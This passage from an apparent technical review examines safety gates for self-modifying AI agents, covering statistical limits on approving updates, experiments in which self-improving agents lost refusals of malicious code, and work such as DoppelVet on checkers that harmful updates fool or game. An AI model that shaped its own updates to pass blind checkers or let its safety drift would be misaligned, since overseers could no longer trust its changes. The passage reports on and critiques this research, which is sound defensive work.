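| Limit relative to benchmarks | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Comparison with the latest version failed under trade-offs, and comparison with the first version lost much of the progress when proposals rose and fell. The policies with error limits did nearly as well as the best alternative in both cases. Their disadvantage was greatest when every proposal was good. All the updating policies then ended at about 80%, but those with error limits took longer to get there.

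These results depend on the patients and the data staying the same. In a further simulation, each candidate was worse than the incumbent on average but looked better at certain times. The policy with a limit on bad approvals accepted some of these candidates and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a model that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also warns that such methods control the error rate only if the data are independent and come from one distribution throughout. A shop whose customers behave differently at Christmas would not meet that condition.

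### Declining power to approve good updates

A window keeps the error budget usable, because the part used by a test becomes available again once that test drops out of the window. The guarantee is weaker because the limit applies to each window rather than to the whole run, so a limit of 0.2 bad approvals in 15 steps allows about 2 in 150.

With a permanent budget, the gate never recovers the error allowance it has used, so it gradually loses the ability to approve good updates. Statisticians call this *alpha-death*, after the usual symbol for a test's error level. Wu and colleagues calculated the loss for the Statistical Gödel Machine, which has a permanent budget. In their example, the candidate wins 55% of comparisons with the incumbent and loses 45%, and the gate can make at most 512 comparisons per attempt. The last column gives the highest probability that any test could achieve with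 the same error level and number of comparisons.

| Attempt | Probability of passing the gate's test | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but only tests with more than 512 comparisons could keep this gate useful for long. In the shop's earlier example, the hundredth attempt required only twice as many test cases as the first. The decline therefore comes from combining a permanent budget with tests of a fixed size.

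ZayxShawn objects that a fixed correction for repeated testing requires the operator to know the number of tests in advance. A significance threshold that shrinks with each test, such as $0.05/[k(k+1)]$ for the $k$-th test, avoids that problem. ZayxShawn's other objection, that such corrections miss real gains, is harder to answer if the operator can't run larger tests.

Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years and that an automatic gate handle updates in between.

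### Limited risk and unlimited improvement

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* argues that no test can remove this conflict for a large class of gates. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th candidate if it is unsafe, and $a_n$ the probability that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. Limited total risk then requires $\sum \delta_n$ to be finite, and unending improvement requires $\sum a_n$ to be infinite.

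The theorem concerns gates that act as *classifiers*, which compute features of a candidate and accept it if the features fall within a chosen set $A_n$. It also assumes that safe and unsafe candidates *overlap*, meaning any set of feature values that can contain a safe candidate can also contain an unsafe one.

Let $\ell(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more common the feature value $x$ is among safe candidates than among unsafe ones. If $P^-$ is the distribution of features among unsafe candidates, then

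$$a_n = \int_{A_n} \ell \, dP^-, \qquad \delta_n = \int_{A_n} dP^-.$$

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, then gives for any $\alpha > 1$

$$a_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad C = \left(\int \ell^{\alpha}\, dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose the permitted risk follows a power law, $\delta_n = c/n^p$ with $p > 1$, so that its sum is finite. Then $a_n$ is at most $Cc^\beta/n^{p\beta}$. If $C$ is finite for a large enough $\alpha$, we can choose $\alpha$ so that $p\beta > 1$, and the sum of the $a_n$ is finite too. The gate will then accept only finitely many good updates.

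The limit can be severe. Suppose the gate measures one feature, which follows a bell curve for both safe and unsafe candidates, with averages one standard deviation apart. Suppose also that the risk falls as $1/n^2$ and sums to 0.05. With $\alpha = 3$, the bound on the sum of the $a_n$ is about 0.95. The gate would therefore accept fewer than one candidate on average, even in an endless series of safe ones.

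The theorem doesn't cover schedules that fall more slowly, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$. The sum of these risks is finite, but the sum of their $\beta$th powers isn't, so the proof fails. For features with bell-shaped distributions, the conclusion is also false. The best classifier's acceptance rate for safe candidates exceeds $\delta_n$ by a factor that eventually outgrows any power of $\ln n$, which makes the sum of the $a_n$ infinite. Scrivens argues that power laws cover the schedules that matter in practice, but an operator could choose a slower one.

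A separate result sets a ceiling for any finite number of updates $N$ with total risk $B$, whatever the schedule. For bell-shaped features whose averages are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the expected number of accepted safe updates is at most

$$U^*(N,B) = N \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A gate reaches this ceiling by allowing the same risk, $B/N$, at every update.

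With a million updates, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1, each update is allowed a risk of one in a million. The gate must therefore set its threshold 4.753 standard deviations above the average unsafe candidate, which is 3.753 above the average safe candidate. A safe candidate exceeds that threshold with probability 0.0000872, so the gate accepts about 87 safe candidates over a million updates. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate that accepts half of all safe candidates and never makes an error.

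The ceiling rises slowly with the number of updates (it is 33 for ten thousand) but very quickly with the separation. By the same formula, a separation of 3 allows about 40,000 acceptances, and a separation of 5 allows nearly 600,000, more than the error-free gate in the comparison. An operator can increase the separation by averaging more measurements. If each has a separation of 1 and an independent error, the average of 25 has a separation of $\sqrt{25} = 5$. The figure of 87 therefore applies to a gate that has very little information about each candidate. Extra measurements help less with candidates that are only just unsafe.

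### Tests of eighteen classifiers

Scrivens tested 18 classifier configurations on the robot controller from the Lipschitz ball experiments. About 19% of random changes to the controller were safe. Three of these configurations were gates designed for the task, and each ran for 500 updates. A small network trained once accepted 42% of safe candidates and 37% of unsafe ones. Another, retrained as data came in, rejected every candidate after step 42. The third, which adjusted its estimate of the safety boundary, did worse than random selection, accepting 5% of safe candidates and 9% of unsafe ones.

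The other 15 configurations each combined a standard classifier with one of three sets of features: 13 summary figures such as averages of the weights, the raw weights, or both. They accepted safe candidates only 1.04 to 1.54 times as often as unsafe ones. Deep networks that had classified every training example correctly fell in the middle of that range.

All 18 failed to combine limited risk with unlimited improvement, but this result is less informative than it seems, because most of the gates had a roughly constant error rate, and any constant error rate above zero adds up to unlimited risk over an endless series of updates. In a further test on artificial data with a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe candidates and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it counted as a failure for the same reason. The experiments are good evidence that these classifiers can learn little from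 a controller's weights about whether the robot will hit an obstacle. They don't test gates that become stricter at each update, which are the theorem's subject.

### Why a verifier can do better

Scrivens concludes that gates should verify candidates instead of classifying them. But the main example of a verifying gate, the Lipschitz ball, also fits the theorem's definition of a classifier, because it computes one feature, the distance between the candidate's weights and the incumbent's, and accepts the candidate if that distance is below a threshold.

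The theorem does not apply to the ball because the overlap assumption is false for that feature. Below the threshold there are safe candidates and no unsafe ones. A learned classifier that used the same feature could learn the same rule, but without a proof nobody could be sure that the region contained no unsafe candidates. The gap between the two kinds of gate therefore depends on the information they use about each candidate.

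Scrivens's comparison with methods from safe reinforcement learning supports this reading. A safety shield, which rejects any candidate that breaks a constraint in simulation, made errors when limited to short simulated runs, and its error rates over 200 updates added up to 54. With access to the full safety test, the total fell to 0, and the shield still accepted many safe candidates. A second method also stopped making errors when given full access. A third still made errors, so a gate also has to use the information well.

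The ball is much faster than the shield because it needs no simulation. But its perfect record comes from the run with very small updates, where all 500 candidates were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have made the same decisions.

### A limit on accepted updates in the Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for gates that collect fresh evidence at each attempt. Suppose no possible set of test results is more than $C$ times as likely under the real candidate as under one that brings no improvement. If the test at attempt $k$ would accept the candidate without improvement with probability at most $\alpha_k$, it accepts the real one with probability at most $C\alpha_k$. The expected number of acceptances over the whole series is then at most

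$$\sum_k C\alpha_k \le C\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the total error budget. The number of accepted updates is therefore finite with probability 1.

This bound has the same form as the classifier theorem's, but with an exponent of 1 in place of $\beta$. It therefore holds for every schedule with a finite sum, including the slow ones that the classifier theorem leaves out. However, it requires that the likelihood ratio never exceed $C$, a condition that bell-shaped features don't meet.

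The result gives no useful estimate of when acceptances will stop. With 512 comparisons that each end in a win or a loss, each comparison can at most double the likelihood ratio, so $C = 2^{512}$. With a budget of 0.05, the bound is about $7 \times 10^{152}$ acceptances. The proof also doesn't apply if the number of comparisons per attempt grows without limit. Wu and colleagues therefore say their result doesn't mean that every safe learning system must stop improving.

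### Gains on failures and losses elsewhere

An agent that edits its harness usually works from a list of failures, so its edits may fix those cases and break others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition under which the overall result is still an improvement. Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate, $L$ the amount that changes on failed tasks add to the overall score, and $D$ the average size of the change on previously successful tasks. A task that sometimes fails counts partly in each group. Then

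$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1-Z)D.$$

If 30% of the shop's requests fail and the candidate resolves 20% of those, $L$ is 6 points. If scores on the other 70% change by 5 points on average, the loss there is at most 3.5 points, so the overall gain is at least 2.5 points.

In practice, the gate has only estimates of these quantities. Cai and colleagues' *Two-Gate* rule requires the estimate of $L$ to be at least a threshold $\tau$, and the estimate of $D$ to be at most a threshold $\delta$. It also requires that

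$$\Delta = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat{Z} + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0,$$

where $\hat{Z}$ is the estimated failure rate and each $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely error in one estimate. With $\tau = 0.06$, $\delta = 0.05$ and possible errors of 1 point each, $\Delta$ is 0.0074. Measurement error has reduced the guaranteed gain from 2.5 points to about 0.7.

If the error probabilities of all the steps sum to at most $\beta$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains $\Delta$ over the accepted updates. Bio-creep can't lower the overall score, because each accepted update has to raise that score and a gain on another measure can't offset a loss in it. If the mix of tasks changes over time, Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated change from the guarantee, so a large enough change removes the guarantee.

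Like other guarantees about averages, this one doesn't protect small groups of tasks. An average change of 5 points on previously successful tasks could mean that 5% of them now fail every time.

### A ceiling that depends on the evidence

The Two-Gate rule blocks every update once the agent gets close enough to a perfect score. It treats the whole permitted change on successful tasks as a possible loss, and the gains on failed tasks have to exceed that loss. If the shop's agent resolves 96% of requests, fixing every remaining failure would add 4 points. But a permitted change of 5 points on the 96% it already resolves counts as a possible loss of 4.8 points. The gate therefore can't approve any update, even one that fixes every failure without causing new ones. With these settings, the gate can't approve updates once the success rate reaches about 95.2%. Measurement errors totalling 2 points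 would lower that limit to about 93.3%.

The *Measured-margin* rule instead estimates how much each candidate loses on previously successful tasks and subtracts that loss rather than the permitted maximum. It also ignores gains on those tasks, which the Two-Gate rule counts as changes. At a success rate of 96%, a candidate that fixes half the remaining failures and breaks nothing adds 2 percentage points, so it can pass if the allowance for measurement error is smaller than that.

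Achieving that accuracy requires more data as the remaining room for improvement shrinks. In the case that Cai and colleagues analyse, halving the gap to a perfect score roughly quadruples the numbers of failed tasks, reference observations and runs per task that are enough for the Measured-margin rule. They also prove that, in the worst case, any reliable method needs a number of candidate runs that grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap.

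In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, agents proposed 288 changes to their harnesses, and only 2 passed validation. In larger evaluations on separate tasks, an estimated 26% to 39% of the proposals met the experiment's target for gains and changes, depending on how the agents generated them, but these estimates are very uncertain. The target allowed an average change of 50 points on previously successful tasks, so meeting it guaranteed an overall gain only if more than 90% of tasks had failed before.

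The gate rejected one good update because 48 validation tasks were too few to confirm that it was an improvement. In the original validation, its estimated contribution on failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the target of 5. Repeated runs on the separate tasks showed a gain of at least 5.6 points, with 95% confidence.

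## Experiments on self-modifying agents with and without gates

Cai and colleagues judged harness edits by an agent's score, which can rise while the agent becomes less safe. Experiments on agents without a safety gate show how much less safe an agent can become.

### Safety decline without a gate

Shao and colleagues tested agents designed to improve at ordinary tasks, mostly coding, on standard safety benchmarks before and after the improvement. The update loops never used these benchmarks, so the safety measure was independent of the score the loops were meant to raise.

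| What changed | How the agent improved | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A small coding model set itself problems and solved them | Requests for malicious code refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | A computer-use agent trained on tasks aimed at its own failures | Risky tasks in which it completed an unsafe action | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of bug fixing | Requests for malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
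| Workflow | An automatic search revised a coding workflow 20 times | Requests for malicious code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The evidence on agents that update their own weights is the most extensive. Four models trained on problems they had set themselves, and safety declined in all 14 before-and-after comparisons. On three benchmarks of general harmful requests, the share of safe replies fell by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. The smallest of these drops could be chance, because that benchmark has only 300 prompts. But on a benchmark with about 21,000 prompts, all four models declined by 5.7 to 9.4 points, far more than sampling error would produce. When the experimenters repeated the training on two models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety drifted downwards throughout.

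Safety fell even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a gate that only screened the data would have missed the problem. The experiments don't show that self-generated data is worse than other data, because they didn't include a comparison with the same amount of training on problems chosen by people. A gate has to test the resulting weights whether or not self-generated data is worse.

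The workflow change would also have been hard to catch by reading it. The final version made three separate attempts at each problem and then picked the best. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so it chose a working malicious program over a harmless imitation that only printed messages.

Memory can change an agent's behaviour more suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, Shao and colleagues gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they became much less safe. The logs recorded that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. This was one run with few test queries, but it suggests that the shop should test changes to memory as they happen, because a monthly test could leave a changed agent in service for weeks.

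The study's tool experiments measured how often agents accept unsafe tools, not how much the agents' safety declined. Agents that wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. When asked to turn software packages with hidden malicious code into tools, the most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time.

Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may not show declines of the same size. Except in some of the memory tests, the main comparisons also use only one trained or evolved version of each agent, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training or evolution were repeated.

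### A gate based on coding scores

A loop can have a gate and still leave safety untested. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while the weights of its language model stay fixed. It starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and builds up an archive of versions of itself. Each iteration has four steps:

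1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and usually attempts more tasks, up to 200 for the most promising versions.

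A child therefore doesn't have to improve on its parent to enter the archive. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent. If a version solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

A version that solves 50% of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets 0.047. Once the better version has four working children, its weight drops to 0.1, so it is picked about twice as often as the weaker one.

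Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, which might have led it to tailor its edits to those tests. But the best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, which suggests much of the improvement was general.

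The archive seems to have helped. A variant that always built on its latest working version reached only 23% on SWE-bench, and one that always picked the top scorer reached 39.7%. The best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored lower than their parents. A gate that required every version to score at least as high as its parent would have ended that line. A designer could avoid this by letting weaker versions into a sandboxed archive and applying the strict gate only to versions that will be deployed.

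Zhang and colleagues ran each variant only once on SWE-bench, so the differences between variants are uncertain. They ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got consistent results. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and testing a single agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. At that price, the 9,456 paired comparisons in the earlier shop example would cost about $110,000 for one update. Statistical gates with small error budgets are therefore hard to afford for agents whose tasks take many steps.

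The loop did not test whether an agent still refused harmful requests, respected its permissions or wrote secure code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated selection could amplify faults that the benchmark doesn't measure. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, monitored the code changes, and reported no harmful behaviour. This is limited reassurance, because Shao and colleagues found a large drop in refusals after only 20 rounds of optimising a coding workflow.

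The main additions in later systems widen what the self-modification loop can explore or change, but they are not safety tests. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures how productive a version's descendants are as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Hyperagents also lets the system edit the procedure for making modifications, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive and parent-selection rules fixed.

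### Testing what an update might break

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested a gate that checks whether an update meant to fix one failure does damage elsewhere. Their agents work through a series of tasks and write new rules for themselves in plain language when their scores stall or drop. The gate then replays up to three earlier failures and up to two *protected cases*, which are earlier sessions that went well on at least one measure. It keeps the rule if the target measure rises by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and no measure falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case. All scores run from 0 to 1.

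In the shop, a new rule might require the agent to settle every complaint in a single reply. That could fix conversations that had stalled, but it could also make the agent skip an identity check in a conversation where it had correctly stopped to do one. Replaying that conversation with the new rule would reveal the error.

The gate rejected 383 rules after replaying cases. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. This is good evidence that a gate should test behaviour that an update isn't supposed to change. The 55% is a share of the rejected rules, not of all proposed rules.

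Some of the rejected rules may have been useful, but Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how many. They also didn't check whether replaying the same rule would give the same verdict, although the agents' behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose the gate compares four measures on five cases, and each of the 20 comparisons has an independent 5% probability of showing a drop by chance. The gate would reject a harmless rule 64% of the time. Replaying each case several times would reduce these errors but take more computation.

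The gate can also miss harm. It uses at most two protected cases and doesn't choose them for their relevance to the new rule. If it has no suitable cases to replay, it checks whether the failure becomes less common over the next three sessions, without using any protected cases. A further check replays all the stored cases under the full set of active rules, because rules that are harmless separately may do damage together.

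To measure the harness's overall effect, the experimenters ran four language models on four sets of tasks, with and without it. Task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs of model and task set, although the difference was statistically clear in only two. Reliability over four attempts at each task was higher in 12 pairs and equal in the other four. These results are more trustworthy because they came from the benchmarks' own graders rather than the evaluator that the gate used.

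But the gated agent was compared with an agent that couldn't write its own rules. Without a third group of agents that kept every rule they wrote, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the gate rather than the rules. The experiments also measured success at tasks. The same gate could protect a safety rule if the shop added a measure of unchecked refunds, but these experiments don't show that it would do so reliably.

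### A confidence gate that the main runs left out

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (July 2026) presents SEA, a system whose setup resembles a test of a stricter statistical gate. SEA's language model stays frozen. A small adjustable layer chooses among short pieces of strategic advice, such as "localize and edit early", and a versioned harness holds the prompts, tools and step limits. Controllers outside the agent decide which changes to keep. Each round, they write a certificate to a ledger that records the decision, the measurements behind it and the error budget spent, so an auditor can later reconstruct what happened.

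The gate tests a harness edit by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculating a lower confidence bound on the gain. It then subtracts a correction for how much the edit shifts the distribution of scores, and accepts the edit if the result is no more than a small tolerance below zero. The gate took about 90 minutes per round, compared with about 7 minutes for the rest of the system. Biswa Sengupta, who developed SEA at JPMorgan Chase, therefore switched it off in the full-system runs, so the headline results don't test it.

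Those results come from 52 SWE-bench tasks. The table shows four configurations with GPT-5.5 as the language model, each run once.

| Configuration | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 28 |
| Control: SEA's framework with its algorithms off | 29 |
| Eight algorithms on, harness-edit gate off | 34 |
| Harness-edit gate on, all other algorithms off | 36 |

Sengupta attributes the gain from 29 to 34 to the algorithms, but the last row makes this hard to accept. In that run, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent had the same settings as the control but solved seven more tasks. If two runs of the same configuration can differ by seven, a difference of five could easily be chance. Four other language models also solved one to four more tasks with the algorithms on, which is mild support for some benefit, though only one of those comparisons used the proper control.

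The only live evidence about the gate comes from the run with it turned on, in which it blocked every edit. The study didn't evaluate the rejected edits separately, so it is unknown whether they were harmful, useful or neutral.

A simpler test in SEA did produce an informative rejection. About half of the proposed code edits in one part of the system were failing to apply, apparently because of stray formatting copied from a list of changes. A person might well have added a few lines to strip the formatting. SEA tried that repair on 34 recorded failures, and it fixed none of them, because the edits targeted code that an earlier patch had already replaced. The test took little effort because running an edit shows whether it applies.

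### A drift monitor without a comparison group

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect a loss of alignment while a model improved its own work. Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. The tasks were divided equally among programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each cycle changed only the model's prompt, which included feedback on its last answer, and not its weights, so the experiment tests repeated revision more than lasting self-modification.

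The monitor calculates a *Goal Drift Index*, which compares the current answer with the first one:

$$\mathrm{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}.$$

Each $\Delta$ measures one kind of change, and the last compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. The experimenters set the weights and the threshold using human labels from a small set of calibration tasks. The process is supposed to stop if the index passes 0.44, if the answer breaks every listed constraint, or if the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high.

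Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, and from 0.678 to 0.704 on the misconception questions. The checks found 170 constraint violations on the misconception questions, more than half of them fabricated claims, and none in the other two areas. The average index stayed below the threshold in all three areas.

These figures don't show that the safeguards worked. Sahoo and colleagues compare their system with an imagined one that has no monitoring, but they didn't run one, so violations might have been just as rare without the safeguards. They also don't report how many useful revisions the stopping rules prevented. They give the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. They report a total of 3,780 cycles, which is what 189 tasks would produce if each ran for all 20, so it is unclear whether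 the rules ever stopped a run early.

The index is also a questionable proxy for safety. It counts a correction to a wrong first answer as drift because the meaning changes, yet it would barely change if an answer kept the same wording and added one false claim. The constraint checks are more relevant, but the strictest stopping rule let the process continue as long as the answer satisfied at least one constraint. For the shop, counting refunds issued without an identity check would be more useful than measuring how much the conversations differ.

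### Updates aimed at safety

An update loop can also include steps meant to restore or improve safety. Shao and colleagues tested simple repairs on some of their degraded agents. For weights, they added a short round of safety training. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently. For the workflow, they instructed the agent to pay attention to safety at the step where it picks an answer.

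| What changed | Safety measure | Before the updates | After the updates | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe replies to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Requests for malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Requests for malicious code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the repairs restored safety to its original level. Going back to the old version would, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned since. This is a reason to reject an unsafe update before it takes effect instead of relying on a later correction. Shao and colleagues recommend running a safety test suite before any self-modification goes live, but they didn't test such a gate.

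A warning in the prompt worked better for tools. When the experimenters told the agent to assess each package and refuse unsafe ones, one model's refusals rose from 7.3% to 69.0%, but it still accepted about three in ten malicious packages. The test included only malicious packages, so it didn't measure how many safe ones the more cautious agent would refuse.

Designers could also make safety part of what the loop optimises. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for the Darwin Gödel Machine and made a preliminary attempt to use it against hallucination (presenting invented information as fact).

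But a measure becomes a less informative check once the proposer is optimizing for it. If the shop asked its agent to reduce unchecked refunds, the shop should judge the result on test conversations the agent had never seen, and separately check that honest customers could still get refunds.

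## Experiments on checkers that miss harm or are gamed

A checker can pass a harmful update because it lacks evidence of the harm, because it misjudges the evidence it has, or because the proposer has optimised the update to pass. Suppose the shop's gate reads only how many requests the agent resolved. It can't tell whether the agent checked a customer's identity before paying a refund. A model that reads the whole conversation could tell, but it might overlook the missing check. If the shop rewards the proposer for accepted edits, the proposer may settle on wording that this model regularly overlooks. Running more test conversations through the same checker would solve none of these problems. (A wrong specification is a separate fault, because the checker then applies a bad rule correctly.)

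### Updates that a gate cannot tell apart

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies updates that get identical scores but differ in safety. In one example, an agent in a grid world must reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. The gate uses the task reward and the number of moves. Four updates each earn a reward of 50 in 5 moves, but the two that leave the sushi alone get a hidden safety score of 50, while the two that displace it get 0.

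Let the *readout* $r(u)$ be every value the gate reads when it tries update $u$ on a fixed set of cases. Two updates $u$ and $v$ are *verifier-equivalent* if their readouts are identical. Then for any decision rule $g$,

$$r(u) = r(v) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r(u)) = g(r(v)).$$

The proof uses only the fact that the same input gives the same output, but it rules out the common repair of moving the acceptance threshold or recalibrating the scores. Either change gives a new $g$ that still treats $u$ and $v$ alike. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. If the gate accepts both updates with probability $a$, it wrongly accepts the harmful one with probability $a$ and wrongly rejects the safe one with probability $1-a$. These error probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a gate whose decisions didn't depend on the updates.

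Duan and colleagues ran every candidate program in six grid worlds. In four of them, they found programs with the same readout but different safety outcomes. The problem therefore depends on the task and on what the gate reads. The shop can add the order of tool calls to the readout to cover a rule it already knows about. A comparison like DoppelVet's is more useful for harms that nobody thought to score.

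### The matched alternative

DoppelVet looks for a second update that the existing gate can't distinguish from the candidate, and compares how the two behave:

1. It saves the agent's current state and fixes a set of cases to replay.
2. It generates small variations on the candidate, runs each from a copy of that state, and keeps only those whose readouts match the candidate's exactly.
3. Among these, it picks the one whose visible behaviour differs most from the candidate's. For conversations, half of this difference comes from the sequence of tools used and half from the full record. The search doesn't use any safety labels.
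4. It shows a judge model the records of both runs and asks whether the candidate adds a material safety risk compared with the alternative. It asks again with the records in the opposite order and averages the two risk scores.
5. It admits the candidate if the average is below a lower threshold, rejects it if the average reaches an upper threshold, and abstains in between. The candidate must also pass fixed checks, such as whether it is compatible with the saved state.

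Suppose the shop's candidate is a note in the agent's memory that says "Issue the refund once you have found the order", and a variation adds "and looked up the customer". If both notes resolve the same test conversations, the old gate scores them equally. A judge that compares the two records side by side is more likely to detect that one lacks a customer lookup.

The gate also abstains, leaving the incumbent in place, if it finds no equivalent update that behaves differently or if the judge's verdict depends on the order of the records. A favourable comparison doesn't show that the candidate is safe, because both updates could be unsafe. If both notes let the agent pay refunds to the wrong account, the judge has no difference in that behaviour to detect.

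### Detection and the ten-generation loop

Duan and colleagues measured detection with *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They tested nine judge models on grid worlds and on customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench. The table shows four of the models and the average of all nine.

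| Judge | Grid worlds, candidate only | Grid worlds, with alternative | Conversations, candidate only | Conversations, with alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.493 | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.651 | 0.970 | 0.694 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |
| Mean of nine | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |

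The theorem about equal readouts doesn't apply to the "candidate only" columns, because those judges read the record of what the candidate did, not just its scores. On the grid worlds, that record was enough for the two strongest models, and adding the alternative made almost no difference. The alternative helped weaker models a great deal, and it helped every model on the conversations.

The form of the question also mattered. Given both grid-world records, GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.391 when asked to judge the candidate's risk in absolute terms and 0.925 when asked to compare the two. With Qwen2.5-32B, a panel of four critics that each read only the candidate's record had an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.970 for direct comparison, even though the panel read more than twice as much text.

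Parts of the test favour checking by comparison. In the grid worlds, harm was itself defined by comparison, since a candidate counted as harmful if its hidden score was materially lower than a reference program's. In the conversations, the second record came from a run without the new memory, and the experimenters included only runs that broke no rule. A deployed gate may have no comparison run known to be safe.

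The experimenters then let 464 grid-world programs update themselves for ten generations, with each accepted candidate becoming the next program. They turned rollback off, so only the gate could prevent harm. A run counted as degraded if any accepted version had a lower hidden score than the starting program.

| Gate | Runs that accepted a harmful update | Degraded at some point | Degraded at the end |
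|---|---|---|---|
| Task scores only | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| Judge reads the candidate's record | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Four critics read the candidate's record | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

The fall from 30.39% to 0.43% means 2 programs degraded instead of 141. DoppelVet still accepted 89.58% of the safe updates it encountered, more than the gates that judged candidates by their records alone did.

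These results are strong for grid worlds, where behaviour never varies between runs and a computer can try every program. The evidence from conversations is much weaker. Of the 364 pairs of memory notes that the system generated, 168 had identical task scores, and 28 of those differed in safety. The judge picked the safer note in 17 of the 28 cases, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. In new conversations, the notes that DoppelVet chose led to 34 rule violations in 176 runs, compared with 40 for the notes that the existing gate chose.

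Exact matches would also become rare in a larger test. The experiments with memory notes required equal scores on only two replays of a task. If a variation has a 95% chance of matching the candidate's score on each conversation, it matches on both of two conversations 90% of the time but on all of 50 only 8% of the time. The shop would have to try many variations, accept approximate matches or abstain on most updates. If it accepted approximate matches, the scores alone might distinguish the two updates.

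Replay is also difficult. The shop can't restart a conversation with a real customer who has already received a refund, though it can restart a scripted one from a saved state. When the agent changes what it says, a simulated customer has to reply, and the reply may be unrealistic.

### Judges that misread complete evidence

On the grid worlds, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance even though it had the candidate's full record, so its failure came from poor judgement rather than missing evidence.

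Judgement is harder still when the proposed change is a plan that nobody has tried, such as a new training procedure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. A language model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least 2 points apart.

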